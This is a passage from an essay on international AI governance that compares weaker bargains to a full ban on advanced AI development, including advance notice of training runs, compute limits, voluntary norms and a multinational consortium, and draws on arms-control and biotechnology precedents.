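Repression would also weaken the ban, because inspectors depend on whistleblowers to find small secret projects, and researchers who fear their own government are less likely to come forward. The drafters propose narrow powers, public reporting and international oversight as safeguards, which would help most in countries with independent courts. A dictatorship could accept the inspectors and comply with the agreement while using the ban as a reason to watch its scientists.

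### Weaker bargains

Governments could avoid some of these dangers by agreeing to less.

| Bargain | What needs inspecting | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Advance warning of large training runs | Large data centres, to check that each run matches its notice | All research, smaller runs, and the announced runs themselves |
| Limits on visible stages only | Chips, chip factories and large data centres | Better algorithms, which gradually defeat the limit |
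| Norms without inspection | Nothing | Secret violations of every kind |
| Joint or international ownership | Everything outside the shared project that might compete with it | Accidents and abuse of power inside the shared project |

MIRI includes advance warning as an early step towards its full agreement. American and Chinese officials would tell each other about major training runs before they began. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. Notice reduces the chance that one side mistakes routine work for a sudden bid for dominance. But it would not stop the work, so it does little for people who fear the result no matter who achieves it.

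Strong limits would also need to apply to stages of research that inspectors can see. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) defend a "Compute Pause Button", which would restrict access to the computing power needed for dangerous training runs. Inspectors would not have to judge scientists' ideas or track scientists between jobs. But as Finke notes, AI would keep improving below the limit. Forethought would start by halting the construction of new chips and factories while software improved slowly under supervision. This would slow any later race, but software leaks to secret projects much more easily than hardware does.

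**Norms.** Scientists can sometimes restrain themselves without inspectors. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain genetic experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. Altmann wanted codes of conduct for nanotechnology to cover military as well as civilian research. For AI, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war, and some of that restraint could begin without inspectors. Norms are inexpensive and expose no secrets. They work best when few people want to break them, which was more likely at Asilomar than it would be among companies and armies that expect superintelligence to make them dominant. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) avoid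 the problem of compliance because they don't try to limit the pace of AI. They want the United States to concentrate on withstanding the effects, which would help against hostile armies but much less against a superintelligence that nobody could control.

The model for joint ownership is the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, whose members would ban the development of advanced AI anywhere else. As in the 1946 plan, any outside project would be a violation whatever its purpose, but inspectors would still have to find it. The AI agreement's drafters doubt that an international body would know how to control a superintelligence any better than a company does, though they would consider a cautious, globally monitored project once that problem was closer to a solution. The members would also need to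 agree in advance on who could use what the project built. A government that expected to lose that argument would have a reason to keep a secret laboratory.
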